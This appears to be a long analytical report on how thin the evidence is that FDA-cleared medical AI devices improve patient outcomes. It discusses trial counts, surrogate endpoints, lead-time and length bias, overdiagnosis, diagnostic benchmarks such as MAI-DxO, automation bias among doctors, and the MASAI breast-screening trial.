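This trial has most of the features that the 2026 method handles badly. It ran from October 2022 to February 2024, so the company could not have reported its results when it applied for the 2023 clearance. Edwards supplied no products for it and had no role in running it or analyzing the data. *Hypotension prediction index guided goal directed therapy*, the protocol published by Ripollés-Melchor, Carrasco-Sánchez and colleagues, reports no funding. But the trial was on ClinicalTrials.gov, and the abstract of the results names the device, its maker, complications and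 mortality, so the PubMed search could have found it if the HPI was among the devices searched.

The endpoint would probably have qualified as major illness. A strict reviewer could object that doctors diagnose kidney injury partly from a blood test, and the study's rules exclude physiological measurements with no link to a clinical outcome. The study's supplementary spreadsheet lists the registry numbers of the 34 trials, so readers can check whether this one is included. If it is not, either the search missed it or the device was never in the sample. The spreadsheet does not list primary endpoints, so it cannot show whether this trial is one of the three.

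### Other counts of FDA devices

At least three other teams have counted the studies behind devices on the FDA's list. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues (2024) examined 521 devices. MedTech Dive reports that they found validation data from real patients for 292 devices, and prospective testing for 148, or 28% of the 521. The team called a study prospective if it tested the device in patient care or used data collected after the study began. Lin and colleagues recorded study designs and results from the FDA's summaries for their 691 devices. Windecker, Baj and colleagues (2025), in *Generalizability of FDA-Approved AI-Enabled Medical Devices for Clinical Use*, reviewed 903 devices authorized up to August 2024. According to RAPS (2025), a society for regulatory professionals, the reviewers used public data on devices from all three routes to the market.

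| Count | Devices | What the researchers looked for | Randomized trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues | 521 | Any test on data from real patients | 22 devices (4.2%) |
| Lin and colleagues | 691 | Study designs and results in FDA summaries | 6 devices (0.9%) |
| Windecker and colleagues | 903 | Clinical studies at the time of authorization | 2% of studies |
| Abulibdeh and colleagues | 1,357 | Linked trials on ClinicalTrials.gov | At most 13 devices (1.0%) |

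The last figure is an inference. The 2026 abstract implies that 21 of the 34 studies were observational, which would leave at most 13 that could have been randomized.

The 2024 count is the hardest to reconcile with the 2026 one. Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues found 22 devices with randomized trials and 148 with some prospective testing, on a list less than half as long. The FDA rarely removes devices from its list, so most of these should have been among the 1,357. At least nine devices with randomized trials therefore seem to be missing from the 34. Many of the 148 devices presumably had accuracy tests that nobody registered or that the FDA summary did not link to a registry. The 34 is best understood as a count of devices with a traceable registration, and many more devices have had some prospective testing.

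However, a device tested in a randomized trial does not necessarily belong among the three, because the trial may measure how many polyps the doctor finds or how quickly a scan reaches a specialist, rather than patient outcomes. The 22 trials show that the search missed studies, but not how many of those studies had a patient-centered primary endpoint.

Lin and colleagues also found three devices whose FDA summaries reported patient outcomes, but this may not confirm Abulibdeh and colleagues' count, because the two studies used different criteria and may have counted entirely different devices. Lin and colleagues gave overall survival and vital signs as examples of patient outcomes, but a vital sign such as blood pressure would normally be a surrogate under the 2026 rules. They also accepted an outcome reported anywhere in the summary, while Abulibdeh and colleagues required it to be the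 primary endpoint of a registered trial.

The abstract by Lin and colleagues reports that six devices, or 1.6%, had randomized trials, but this percentage covers only the 368 devices whose summaries reported a study design. The other 323 summaries gave no design, though studies may still have been done. Six is 0.9% of all 691 devices. The 2% for Windecker and colleagues comes from *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, an article on the language of medical AI, and is a share of investigations, not devices. The same article reports that 8% of the investigations were prospective and that 24% of the 903 devices had not been through a clinical performance study.

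A cardiology figure is similar but harder to interpret. *Reproducibility Before Treatment Decision Rules* reports that 277 of 1,016 authorized AI devices had uses in cardiology and that high-quality clinical trials supported only 3.2%. If the percentage refers to the 277, trials supported about nine devices.

A review of the European market took 100 AI products with the CE mark, which a medical device needs for sale in the European Union, and looked for peer-reviewed studies of them. It found none on the performance of 64 products, according to *Tempering Expectations on the Medical Artificial Intelligence Revolution*. The remaining 36% is far higher than 0.2%, mainly because a product needed only a published study of how well it performed, not a trial that measured patients' health.

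### Counts that start from published trials

Most of these FDA counts depend on what companies disclosed, so they may omit the same trials. Reviews that search medical journals offer a partial check, because they can find a published trial regardless of who ran it or whether it appears in the FDA's files.

In *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026) searched five databases up to the end of May 2026 for studies in which doctors or nurses saw the AI's output while they could still act on it, and which compared the results with care without the tool. Only nine studies qualified, six of them randomized, even though the review also covered tools that the FDA has never reviewed. Measures of care, such as the time to antibiotics, improved fairly consistently. Four studies reported fewer deaths, but three of those were not randomized,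 and just one randomized trial had mortality as its primary endpoint. The review left out surgery, closed intensive-care units and children, so it would not have included the HPI trials.

A broader review, *Effectiveness of Artificial Intelligence Systems in Healthcare* (Ceccarelli, Montagnani and colleagues, 2026), reports more encouraging results. It found 54 randomized trials up to January 2026 and rated 40 of them (74%) as positive. It cites an earlier review by Han and colleagues that found 86 such trials by 2023. The 2026 review has fewer trials because it used different inclusion criteria. For example, it excluded studies done entirely in radiology settings with no clinical component.

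These 54 or 86 trials are not comparable with the three devices, because Ceccarelli and colleagues counted diagnostic accuracy as a clinical outcome. A trial in which software helped doctors find more polyps could therefore be positive without showing whether patients became healthier. The largest group, with 22 trials, tested programs that talk to patients or coach them, for example about depression or chronic pain. Some of these trials measured symptoms or disability, which would be patient-centered under the 2026 rules, but such programs have little in common with the imaging software that makes up most of the FDA list. Twelve of the 54 trials compared the AI with no treatment or a waiting list, which is an easier test than comparing it with good ordinary care.

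### Two failures that do not illustrate FDA clearance

Abulibdeh and colleagues support their case with two well-known failures. One is the Epic Sepsis Model, which the health-records company Epic built into its hospital software. In a 2021 evaluation by Wong and colleagues, it missed two-thirds of sepsis patients. The other is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which suggested cancer treatments. The FDA does not appear to have cleared either.

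The 2026 article does not explicitly say that the FDA cleared the Epic model, but it presents the model as an example of what happens when poorly tested devices reach hospitals. The FDA's list suggests that the agency had not reviewed Epic's model. In April 2024 the FDA authorized another company's sepsis program, the Sepsis ImmunoScore from Prenosis, through De Novo, which implies that no suitable predicate existed. If the FDA had already cleared Epic's model, Prenosis could probably have used it as a predicate and applied through 510(k).

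Abulibdeh and colleagues state that hospitals abroad adopted Watson for Oncology "after FDA clearance". They give no clearance number, and the two works they cite there are about how often Watson agreed with doctors, not about regulation. Watson used details from a patient's record to rank treatment options and showed oncologists the supporting literature. It did not read scans. Software of this kind can fall outside the FDA's device rules if doctors can check the reasons for each recommendation. The claim of clearance seems to be an error, though the evidence is more indirect than for Epic.

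The Watson figures are also weaker evidence of failure than they seem. Watson's advice agreed with local doctors' decisions in 33% of cases in a Danish study and in 12% of stomach cancer cases in a Chinese one. Low agreement does not show which treatment was better for the patients, though it would be a good reason not to buy the product. Treatment guidelines also differ between countries.

These cases are evidence that hospitals can adopt influential software without any FDA review, which is a different problem. Under the agency's current guidance, a program that raises an urgent sepsis alarm is a device, so the Epic case raises a question about which products the FDA chooses to regulate. It provides little evidence about whether the 510(k) process is strict enough. Removing both examples doesn't change the number of trials, but it removes the article's most vivid evidence that cleared devices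 have failed patients.

### The missing comparison with other devices

None of these counts shows that AI devices have weaker evidence than other devices. Abulibdeh and colleagues had no comparison group, but they argue that the speed of AI clearances and the growing reach of the products make the gap "uniquely pressing". That argument is about the number of devices and does not show that a typical AI device has had less testing than another new device, such as an ultrasound probe.

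There are reasons to expect a similar result for devices without AI. The 510(k) rules are the same for both, and Lin and colleagues note that about a third of the AI devices cleared through 510(k) descend from devices without AI. A scanner is still the same kind of product after its maker adds an AI program to clean up the images.

Researchers could fairly easily test whether AI devices are unusual by running the same search program on devices without AI that the FDA cleared in the same years and through the same review panels. The panels must match because linked trials were far rarer in radiology than elsewhere. If 0.3% of ordinary radiology devices also had a linked trial, the finding would reflect how the United States regulates radiology equipment, and special rules for AI would be an odd response. If the figure were 5%, AI would look like an exception. Either way, patients whose doctors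 rely on an AI device would still lack evidence that it helps them.

### How much higher the number could be

The exact figure of three is unreliable, but the share of devices tested on patient outcomes would still be small if the true number were many times higher. If the search missed nine out of every ten such devices, the true number would be 30, or 2.2% of the 1,357. The share is also small on the most generous reading of the 2024 count. If all 22 of its randomized trials had used patient-centered primary endpoints, which is very unlikely, they would cover 4.2% of the devices that Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues examined.

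The counts that rely on FDA files could all be too low for the same reason. But Taj and colleagues did not use those files, and they found only one randomized trial in general internal medicine that was designed mainly to measure deaths.

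## How can a more accurate test leave patients no healthier?

The shortage of outcome trials matters partly because better accuracy does not reliably improve health. A test gives a doctor information, and the patient benefits only if several other things go right. Still, there is some reason to expect a benefit. Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, cites an estimate by Newman-Toker and colleagues that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 795,000 people in the United States each year. Fifteen conditions account for more than half of this harm, so software that made doctors suspect those conditions at the right moment could prevent many deaths.

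### From a test result to better health

The imaginary pneumothorax program, which moves X-rays with a suspected collapsed lung up the radiologist's queue, can show where a benefit may get lost. For a patient to end up better off, six things must hold:

1. The output is right. The patient really has a pneumothorax.
2. A doctor sees the output and believes it. After dozens of false alarms, a busy radiologist may open flagged X-rays no sooner than the others.
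3. The decision changes. If the emergency doctor has already noticed that one lung makes no sound and is preparing a chest drain, the flag adds nothing.
4. An effective treatment exists. A drain works well for a large pneumothorax, but many small ones heal on their own.
5. The patient gets the treatment in time. Saving twenty minutes in the reading room helps little if nobody is free to insert the drain for two hours.
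6. The gains exceed the harms. A drain can cause bleeding or infection. Each X-ray that moves up the queue also pushes others down, including those of patients with a serious problem that the program does not look for.

Moderate losses at each step add up to a large one. Suppose that each of the first five steps succeeds for 80% of the patients who got through the step before. Then the program leads to timely, effective treatment for only about 33 of every 100 patients with a pneumothorax. If the program detected every pneumothorax, so that the first step never failed, the number would rise only to about 41. Paying to have someone available to insert drains might help more patients.

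A program can also help patients without being more accurate than the doctors who use it. For example, a program that gets an urgent X-ray read an hour sooner changes the fifth step but not the diagnosis. Taj and colleagues reviewed AI tools in live use in general medicine and concluded that benefit seemed to depend as much on how hospitals routed and acted on alerts as on how well the model separated ill patients from well ones.

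### Six levels of efficacy

In 1991 Fryback and Thornbury turned a similar chain into a scale for judging research on medical imaging. Researchers have since applied it to other kinds of diagnostic test. It has six levels:

| Level | What researchers ask | For the pneumothorax program |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Technical efficacy | Does the software process images reliably? | It works on X-rays from every machine in the hospital |
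| 2. Diagnostic accuracy | Does the output match the true diagnosis? | Sensitivity and specificity are both 90% |
| 3. Diagnostic thinking | Do doctors change their minds about what is wrong? | A radiologist looks again and sees a collapse that was easy to miss |
| 4. Therapeutic efficacy | Do doctors treat patients differently? | More patients get a drain, or get it sooner |
| 5. Patient outcome | Are patients healthier? | Fewer patients die or need a ventilator |
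| 6. Societal efficacy | Is the benefit worth the cost to society? | The lives saved justify the license fees and staff time |

According to *Beyond Accuracy*, a review of research methods for infectious-disease tests, Fryback and Thornbury emphasized that each level is necessary but not sufficient. "Necessary" here should mean only that a tool must be accurate enough to act on, since a fast program can help without being more accurate than the radiologist.

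*Radiology in the era of value-based healthcare*, a joint statement by six radiology societies, illustrates why the lower levels are insufficient. A superb MRI of a healthy 42-year-old who has had ordinary back pain for two weeks scores well on the first two levels. An average head CT of a 25-year-old painter who has fallen off a ladder may still do more good, because the painter is much more likely to have an injury that needs urgent treatment. The statement says that imaging is generally thought to add value for patients only from level 4 upward, and that much diagnostic radiology research concerns levels 1 and 2.

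Most evidence that companies give the FDA is at the same two levels. A reader study on stored images provides level 3 evidence, though in an artificial setting, but it cannot provide level 4 evidence.

*Radiology AI Deployment and Assessment Rubric (RADAR)* adapts the scale to AI. It keeps the first five levels, changes the sixth to cost-effectiveness, and adds a seventh for whether a tool works in a particular hospital, because hospitals differ in their patients, computer systems and routines. A program that speeds up stroke care in one hospital may make no difference in another that is already fast. RADAR also shows that those who pay for a tool may not be those who benefit. A radiology department may pay for software that detects strokes while most of the gain goes to neurology, which can make a useful tool hard to buy.

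### Ten more cases found, 0.3 deaths averted

In a hypothetical example, a group of hospitals screens 10,000 people, of whom 100 have a disease, and replaces its old test with AI software. Sensitivity rises from 80% to 90%, while specificity falls from 95% to 93%.

| | Old test | New test | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ill people flagged | 80 | 90 | +10 |
| Ill people missed | 20 | 10 | −10 |
| Healthy people flagged | 495 | 693 | +198 |
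| Positive predictive value | 80 / 575 = 13.9% | 90 / 783 = 11.5% | −2.4 points |

The new test finds 10 more cases than the old one and raises 198 more false alarms. A person it flags is slightly less likely to be ill, but many hospitals would still prefer it because it misses half as many cases.

Whether anyone lives longer depends on what happens to the 10 extra people. Suppose three of them have a form of the disease that would never have harmed them. Doctors would have found the disease in another four while it was still curable, perhaps because of symptoms. That leaves three people who can benefit from the earlier diagnosis. If early treatment cuts their risk of death from 20% to 10%, the new test prevents 3 × 0.10 = 0.3 deaths on average.

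At that rate, the hospitals would have to screen about 33,000 people to prevent one death. For each death prevented, 660 more people would get a false alarm, and 10 more would receive a diagnosis, and probably a treatment, that could only do them harm. Most false alarms end with another scan and some anxious days, but a few lead to biopsies or surgery. If one in every 660 people with a false alarm died from the follow-up, the new test would prevent no deaths on balance.

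An accuracy study does not measure most of the figures this result depends on. If all 10 people had dangerous disease that doctors would otherwise have found too late, software with the same sensitivity and specificity would avert one death among the 10,000, more than three times as many. It would avert two if early treatment also cured everyone, and none if no treatment worked.

Researchers would also count the three harmless cases as correct detections, because a pathologist who looked at tissue from these people would confirm that they had the disease. Software that gets better at finding harmless disease therefore becomes more sensitive, and its makers can truthfully report the improvement.

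### Why early detection can look better than it is

Hospitals and charities often report how long patients live after diagnosis. This is reasonable to tell a patient, but it can be badly misleading when used to compare two ways of finding disease.

Suppose a man's cancer will cause symptoms at 67 and kill him at 70, whatever his doctors do. If they diagnose it from the symptoms, he survives for three years after diagnosis. If a scan finds it at 63, he survives for seven and counts as a five-year survivor, but he still dies at 70. The scan only means that he knows about the cancer for four more years. Epidemiologists call this apparent gain in survival lead-time bias.

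Screening also finds an unrepresentative mix of cancers. Scans can detect slow-growing tumors for longer before symptoms appear, so a scan on any given day is more likely to catch one. Suppose that 100 slow and 100 fast tumors arise each year, and that scans can detect the slow ones for four years before symptoms and the fast ones for one year. On the day of the screening, scans could detect 400 slow tumors and 100 fast ones, so slow tumors would make up four-fifths of the detectable cancers even though they are only half of those that arise. Patients whose cancers are found by screening will then outlive other patients even if treatment is useless. This effect, called length bias, would distort any comparison between patients whose cancers the software flagged and patients who came to the doctor with a lump.

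Overdiagnosis is the extreme case, in which a test finds a tumor that would never have caused trouble because it grows so slowly or the patient is so old or ill. It is easy to confuse with a false alarm, which further tests usually correct. In overdiagnosis the disease is real, so further tests confirm it and the doctor recommends treatment. Neither the doctor nor the patient can normally find out afterward that the treatment was pointless, and the patient may well believe that it was lifesaving.

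Researchers can estimate overdiagnosis only by comparing groups. If screening only finds the same cancers earlier, a screened group will have more diagnosed cancers than an unscreened group at first, but the totals will later become equal. For example, the screened group might have 60 cancers and the unscreened group 50 when screening ends, but both might have 100 ten years later. If the later totals were 106 and 100 instead, about six people in the screened group would have had a diagnosis they did not need. The comparison takes years, and it becomes unreliable if many people in the unscreened group start having scans.

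In one unusually clear case, doctors in South Korea began offering cheap ultrasound scans of the thyroid as an extra during routine cancer screening. The scans were accurate in the sense that the cancers they found were real. Ahn, Kim and Welch reported in 2014 that the rate of thyroid cancer diagnoses had risen fifteenfold between 1993 and 2011, while deaths from the disease stayed about the same. Most of the patients had their thyroid removed, which usually means taking hormone tablets for life.

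AI could make this problem worse, because software that picks up smaller and fainter abnormalities may pick up more harmless ones. Developers might avoid this by training a model on what later happened to patients, instead of on labels from radiologists or pathologists, so that it flags dangerous tumors more readily than harmless ones.

A randomized trial can avoid these illusions if it counts deaths among everyone in each group, including people who never receive a diagnosis. Researchers measure survival from the day they assign people to a group, so an earlier diagnosis doesn't lengthen it. Random assignment gives both groups a similar mix of slow-growing and fast-growing tumors. Overdiagnosis still happens, but it doesn't make the test look beneficial, because finding a harmless cancer prevents no deaths.

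### When a surrogate can stand in for health

Deaths take years to accumulate, so researchers look for a surrogate endpoint that responds sooner. A good surrogate has to do more than predict the outcome. In 1989 the statistician Ross Prentice proposed a strict test. Let Z stand for the treatment that a patient gets, S for the surrogate and T for the true outcome, such as death. Statisticians usually check four conditions:

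- Z affects S.
- Z affects T.
- S predicts T.
- Among patients with the same value of S, T does not depend on Z. In symbols, P(T | S, Z) = P(T | S).

The last condition, which is the hardest to meet, is that the treatment's whole effect on the outcome passes through the surrogate. Suppose researchers use cancer detection as a surrogate in a trial of AI-assisted screening. The surrogate is valid only if women whose cancers are found by screening at clinics that use AI have the same prospects, on average, as those at clinics that don't. Their prospects may differ if the additional cancers that doctors find with AI are smaller or more often harmless.

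Prentice's test is hard to use. To check its conditions, researchers need a trial that has measured the true outcome, which a surrogate is meant to make unnecessary. Even then, a single trial has too much random error to show that the whole effect passes through the surrogate.

For this reason, statisticians also look for agreement across trials. They take trials that measured both endpoints and plot the treatment's effect on the surrogate against its effect on the true outcome in each one. If the points lie close to a line, the effect on the surrogate in a new trial predicts the effect on patients fairly well. Blood pressure is a reasonably good surrogate for stroke by this standard, since drugs that lower it more tend to prevent more strokes. But the relationship may not hold for another outcome or kind of intervention. The Hypotension Prediction Index, for example, reduced episodes of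 low blood pressure during surgery in small trials, yet the trial of 917 patients found no clear reduction in kidney injury.

For most AI devices, nobody can draw such a plot because hardly any trials have measured both endpoints. Much of the best AI evidence relies on two better-studied surrogates, the adenoma detection rate in colonoscopy and interval cancers in breast screening, and each must be justified separately.

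The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) is the classic example of a surrogate failing. By the 1980s cardiologists knew that people with frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppressed the extra beats, and many doctors prescribed them believing they would prevent deaths. In CAST, each patient first took a drug to test whether it suppressed the extra beats. Only patients in whom it did were then randomly assigned to the drug or a placebo. Over an average of ten months, 63 of the 755 patients who took encainide or flecainide died (8.3%), compared with 26 of the 743 who took a placebo (3.5%).

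The extra beats did predict death, and the drugs did suppress them. But the drugs could also trigger fatal heart rhythms, which could not be foreseen by counting extra beats. Software that reads images is unlikely to do as much harm, because it puts nothing into the patient's body. It can still harm patients through false alarms, unnecessary treatment and mistakes by doctors who trust it too much, and a count of detected cancers doesn't measure these effects.

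### What a benchmark score leaves out

Microsoft researchers published benchmark results for the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator (MAI-DxO) in *Science* on October 22, 2026. A benchmark is a fixed set of test cases on which researchers score software. MAI-DxO is a Microsoft research system that runs on general-purpose language models, and it is not an FDA-authorized device. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), most medical AI models analyze all of a patient's information at once. MAI-DxO selects questions, orders tests based on the answers, and revises its list of possible diagnoses as results come in.

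The design dates from an earlier version of the study. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult teaching cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a kind of game. The player, a doctor or an AI system, starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A separate language model, the gatekeeper, has the full case file and reveals a finding only when specifically asked for it. If the player orders a test the original doctors didn't, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result.

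MAI-DxO has one language model play five doctors. One keeps a ranked list of possible diagnoses, for example, while another argues against the leading diagnosis and a third objects to expensive tests that would reveal little. A separate model grades the final answer from 1 to 5 against the published diagnosis. A 4 or 5 counts as correct, on the reasoning that the patient's care would be largely the same.

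EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that MAI-DxO got 83% of the journal cases right in the October study. Doctors got 36% right with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On a second set of more typical emergency department cases, MAI-DxO scored 80% and doctors 47%. MAI-DxO is plainly better at this task than a generalist working alone, but the result belongs at level 2 on Fryback and Thornbury's scale.

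The choice of cases is part of the difficulty. Journals publish cases like these because they are baffling and somebody eventually solved them. Nori and colleagues note that none of the patients was healthy or had a harmless complaint, so they could not measure how often the system would diagnose a disease in someone who did not have one. In the invented screening example, this would be like counting the 10 extra cases but not the 198 extra false alarms. The emergency cases in the October study partly answer this objection, since they are closer to a hospital's everyday cases.

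The result also depends on which doctors the AI is compared with. Fox News' *Microsoft AI beats doctors in simulated diagnosis test* (2026) points out that the doctors were not specialists working together on difficult cases. In the 2025 version, 17 of the 21 doctors worked in primary care, and in practice they would have referred many of these patients to someone else. The doctors scored 20% on average, but the researchers had barred them from looking anything up, partly because the published answers were online. The October results suggest that this rule can matter a lot, because doctors with references did much better than those without.

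A simulation also leaves out most of the work of caring for a patient. In one of the 2025 cases, a patient in the hospital for alcohol withdrawal had swallowed hand sanitizer. An ordinary language model focused on a possible reaction to antibiotics, ordered a brain scan among other tests, and reached the wrong diagnosis at an estimated cost of $3,431. MAI-DxO asked about hand sanitizer before ordering any tests, the simulated patient admitted swallowing it, and MAI-DxO reached the correct diagnosis for $795. But the gatekeeper answers clear questions from the case file, while a real patient might be too confused to answer or might deny it. Nori and colleagues acknowledge that their benchmark also ignores the risk and discomfort of tests, the wait for results and whether a hospital can do the test at all. The benchmark ends at the diagnosis, so no patient receives treatment.

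In another *Science* study, from April 2026, researchers from Harvard Medical School and Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston evaluated an OpenAI model in what Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes as a real-world test. Using emergency patients' information, the model gave a correct or nearly correct diagnosis in 67% of cases, compared with 55% for physicians, according to Semafor's *AI outperforms doctors in ER diagnoses* (2026). David Reich, chief clinical officer of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York, who was not involved in the study, thought the model might be ready for use. He told WRVO (2026) that the open question was how to introduce it "in ways that actually improve care".

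Microsoft plans a study of MAI-DxO at the same Boston hospital. According to EconoTimes, patients will interact with the system, and researchers will compare its assessments with those that doctors make independently. The study would show whether the system remains accurate with real patients, but not whether they recover any better, because it compares only diagnoses.

### How doctors change when software helps them

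A doctor who uses a program may do better or worse than either would alone. In a trial described in Sánchez's review of the research, Goh and colleagues randomly assigned 50 doctors to work through difficult written cases with either their usual references or those references plus GPT-4, an OpenAI language model. The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it (adjusted difference 2 percentage points, 95% confidence interval −4 to 8), while GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

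Doctors who could consult GPT-4, which scored 92% on its own, did about as well as doctors who could not. Goh and colleagues suggested that the doctors may have written poor prompts, stuck to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions, but they did not test these explanations. GPT-4 is now several generations old and many doctors have had more practice with such tools, so a repeat of the trial might well turn out differently. It would still have to measure how doctors perform with the software, because the software's own score did not predict this well the first time.

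Doctors can also trust a device too much and follow its wrong suggestions. In an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on the standard BI-RADS scale. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had made up the suggestions. The first ten were all correct, to build confidence, and 12 of the remaining 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82% to 46%. The effect in clinics is probably smaller, because products in use make far fewer errors and the readings in the experiment had no consequences for patients.

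Doctors can also be less alert when the software flags nothing. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten readers from the British breast-screening service examined 60 cases with and without AI marks. On the cancers that the AI had missed, their median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. If a program marks 90 of every 100 cancers, doctors would find about seven of the other ten at the higher rate but only about four at the lower one. The study was small and its test set contained an unusually high number of AI errors, so the results suggest a risk but don't reliably predict its size in practice.

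In another experiment, the same wrong advice reduced doctors' accuracy by a similar amount whether they were told it came from an AI system or a human expert. Training may not prevent this. In a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI, those who received suggestions with deliberate errors in three of six cases reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered suggestions. Because every doctor had taken the course, the trial can't show whether the course reduced the harm. It is even less certain whether doctors also lose their skill at working without AI, and the only direct evidence Sánchez found comes from colonoscopy.

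In randomized trials of mammography and colonoscopy, doctors with AI support did find more cancers and precancerous polyps. Sánchez suggests that the kind of help the AI gives may explain the difference. A doctor can check a mark on an image by looking at that spot, but checking a proposed diagnosis takes nearly as much reasoning as making one. This seems plausible, though nobody has tested it directly.

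## Does AI that finds more breast cancers save lives?

Nobody knows yet. In MASAI, the Swedish randomized trial of Transpara, radiologists with AI support found more cancers and did far less reading, but the trial did not measure deaths from breast cancer. Its results for interval cancers, which are diagnosed between screenings, were reassuring but did not show a clear reduction. There is reason for caution because an earlier generation of software also looked good on stored mammograms but then made little difference in clinics.

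### The first software for reading mammograms

In 1998 the FDA approved ImageChecker, the first commercial program for computer-aided detection (CAD) on mammograms. Radiologists read the images as usual, then looked again at any spots the program had marked. The FDA reviewed ImageChecker through premarket approval, its strictest route, so weak 510(k) rules cannot explain the program's later results.

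Early evidence suggested that the software could prevent most avoidable misses. Warren Burhenne and colleagues (2000) collected 427 earlier mammograms from women whose cancers were found at a later screening. Radiologists who reviewed these mammograms without knowing the outcome judged that 115 of the women should have been called back. The software marked the cancer in 89 of those 115 cases (77%).

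Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, increased its payment for mammograms read with CAD in 2002, and clinics were soon using it on most screening mammograms. Two large studies examined its effects in routine use. Fenton and colleagues (2007) studied 429,345 mammograms from 43 facilities in three states between 1998 and 2002. Seven facilities introduced CAD during that time, so the team could compare their results before and after the change, and with those of the other 36. Lehman and colleagues (2015) compared 495,818 digital mammograms read with CAD to 129,807 read without it, all from 2003 to 2009.

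| | Fenton, before CAD | Fenton, with CAD | Lehman, without CAD | Lehman, with CAD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 80.4% | 84.0% | 87.3% | 85.3% |
| Specificity | 90.2% | 87.2% | 91.4% | 91.6% |
| Cancers found per 1,000 mammograms | 4.15 | 4.20 | 4.1 | 4.1 |

In the Fenton study, specificity fell by more than chance would explain after CAD arrived, while the rise in sensitivity could easily have been chance. Radiologists also sent about 20% more women for biopsy. Lehman and colleagues found no improvement on any measure with CAD, which they estimated costs the United States more than $400 million a year. Among 107 radiologists who read some mammograms with CAD and some without, sensitivity was lower with it.

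Neither study was randomized, and clinics that bought CAD may have differed from those that did not. But a large benefit would probably have shown up in more than a million mammograms. One likely reason it did not is the number of false marks. If a program puts two false marks on each normal examination, and about four in 1,000 women have cancer, a radiologist has to dismiss about 500 false marks for every cancer. Radiologists may then learn to ignore the marks.

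Current AI is much more accurate than the older computer-aided detection (CAD) programs. It learns from very large numbers of past mammograms, and it can score a whole examination as well as mark spots. AI may therefore succeed where CAD failed, but CAD's failure shows why tests on stored images could not establish whether AI benefits patients.

### What happened in MASAI

Some European programs have two radiologists read each mammogram independently to avoid missing cancers. Chae (2026) points out in *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* that this doubles the work even though the vast majority of examinations are negative. The MASAI trial tested whether AI could safely take over part of that work by randomly assigning 105,934 women, between April 2021 and December 2022, to standard double reading or to reading with AI support.

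Transpara gave each examination in the AI group a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious findings to help the radiologists. According to the plan described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Swedish group investigates how AI can enhance breast screening*, one radiologist would read examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two would read those that scored 10. Most examinations therefore had one reader instead of two. Women in the top 1% of risk would be called back automatically unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

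Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) reported the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening with standard double reading*. The detection rates below come from an earlier analysis of the same women, which Sánchez summarizes.

| | With AI support | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
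| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity | 98.5% | 98.5% |

In MASAI, radiologists found 29% more cancers with AI support (95% confidence interval 9% to 51%), and their reading workload fell by 44%. In an interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, they called back 2.2% of women in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without AI, and 1.5% of women in each group had a false alarm. Unlike the CAD studies, MASAI was randomized and tested the software in an ordinary screening program, so differences between clinics or patients are unlikely to explain the results. The lighter workload is also valuable where breast radiologists are scarce, whether or not AI support reduces deaths.

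### Why "12% fewer" goes too far

The primary endpoint was the interval cancer rate. In its press release *AI support in breast cancer screening*, Lund University, which ran the trial, reported "12 per cent fewer interval cancers" with AI. That figure is correct, since there were 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other group, but it does not establish that AI caused the difference.

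If AI had no effect, each of the 175 interval cancers would have been about equally likely to fall in either group, and chance alone would produce a split at least as uneven as 82 to 93 about four times in ten. The ratio of the interval cancer rate with AI-supported reading to the rate with standard reading was 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.65 to 1.18, which is also consistent with no effect. For every 176 interval cancers under standard reading, there might therefore be as few as 114 or as many as 208 under AI-supported reading.

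The trial did show non-inferiority. The researchers had set a margin of 20% before it began, so AI-supported reading would pass if the data ruled out an interval cancer rate more than 20% higher than with standard reading. AI-supported reading passed because the upper limit was 1.18, just below 1.20. Showing a reduction would have required an upper limit below 1.00, which would take a considerably larger trial.

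Non-inferiority was a sensible aim because radiologists did far fewer readings in the AI group. MASAI provides fairly good evidence that a hospital short of radiologists can drop many second readings without missing more cancers, which is mainly what such a hospital needs to know. It provides weaker evidence that AI would help prevent interval cancers at a hospital that already has enough radiologists.

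The university also reported that the interval cancers in the AI group were less dangerous. The AI group had fewer invasive interval cancers than the other group (75 against 89), fewer that were larger than two centimeters or more advanced (38 against 48), and fewer of the subtypes that tend to be more aggressive (43 against 59). Gommers and colleagues present these figures only as a description. The widest gap is the last, and chance alone would produce one at least that large about one time in nine. The three comparisons also overlap, because a single tumor can be invasive, large and aggressive, so they are not independent evidence. The differences are encouraging, and a larger trial may well confirm them.

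### What interval cancers reveal about deaths

The interval cancer rate is a better surrogate for deaths than the number of cancers found at screening. Finding a harmless cancer raises the detection rate but rarely lowers the interval cancer rate, because few such cancers would have caused a lump before the next examination. Interval cancers also tend to be more aggressive than those found at screening, and a radiologist could have caught some of them.

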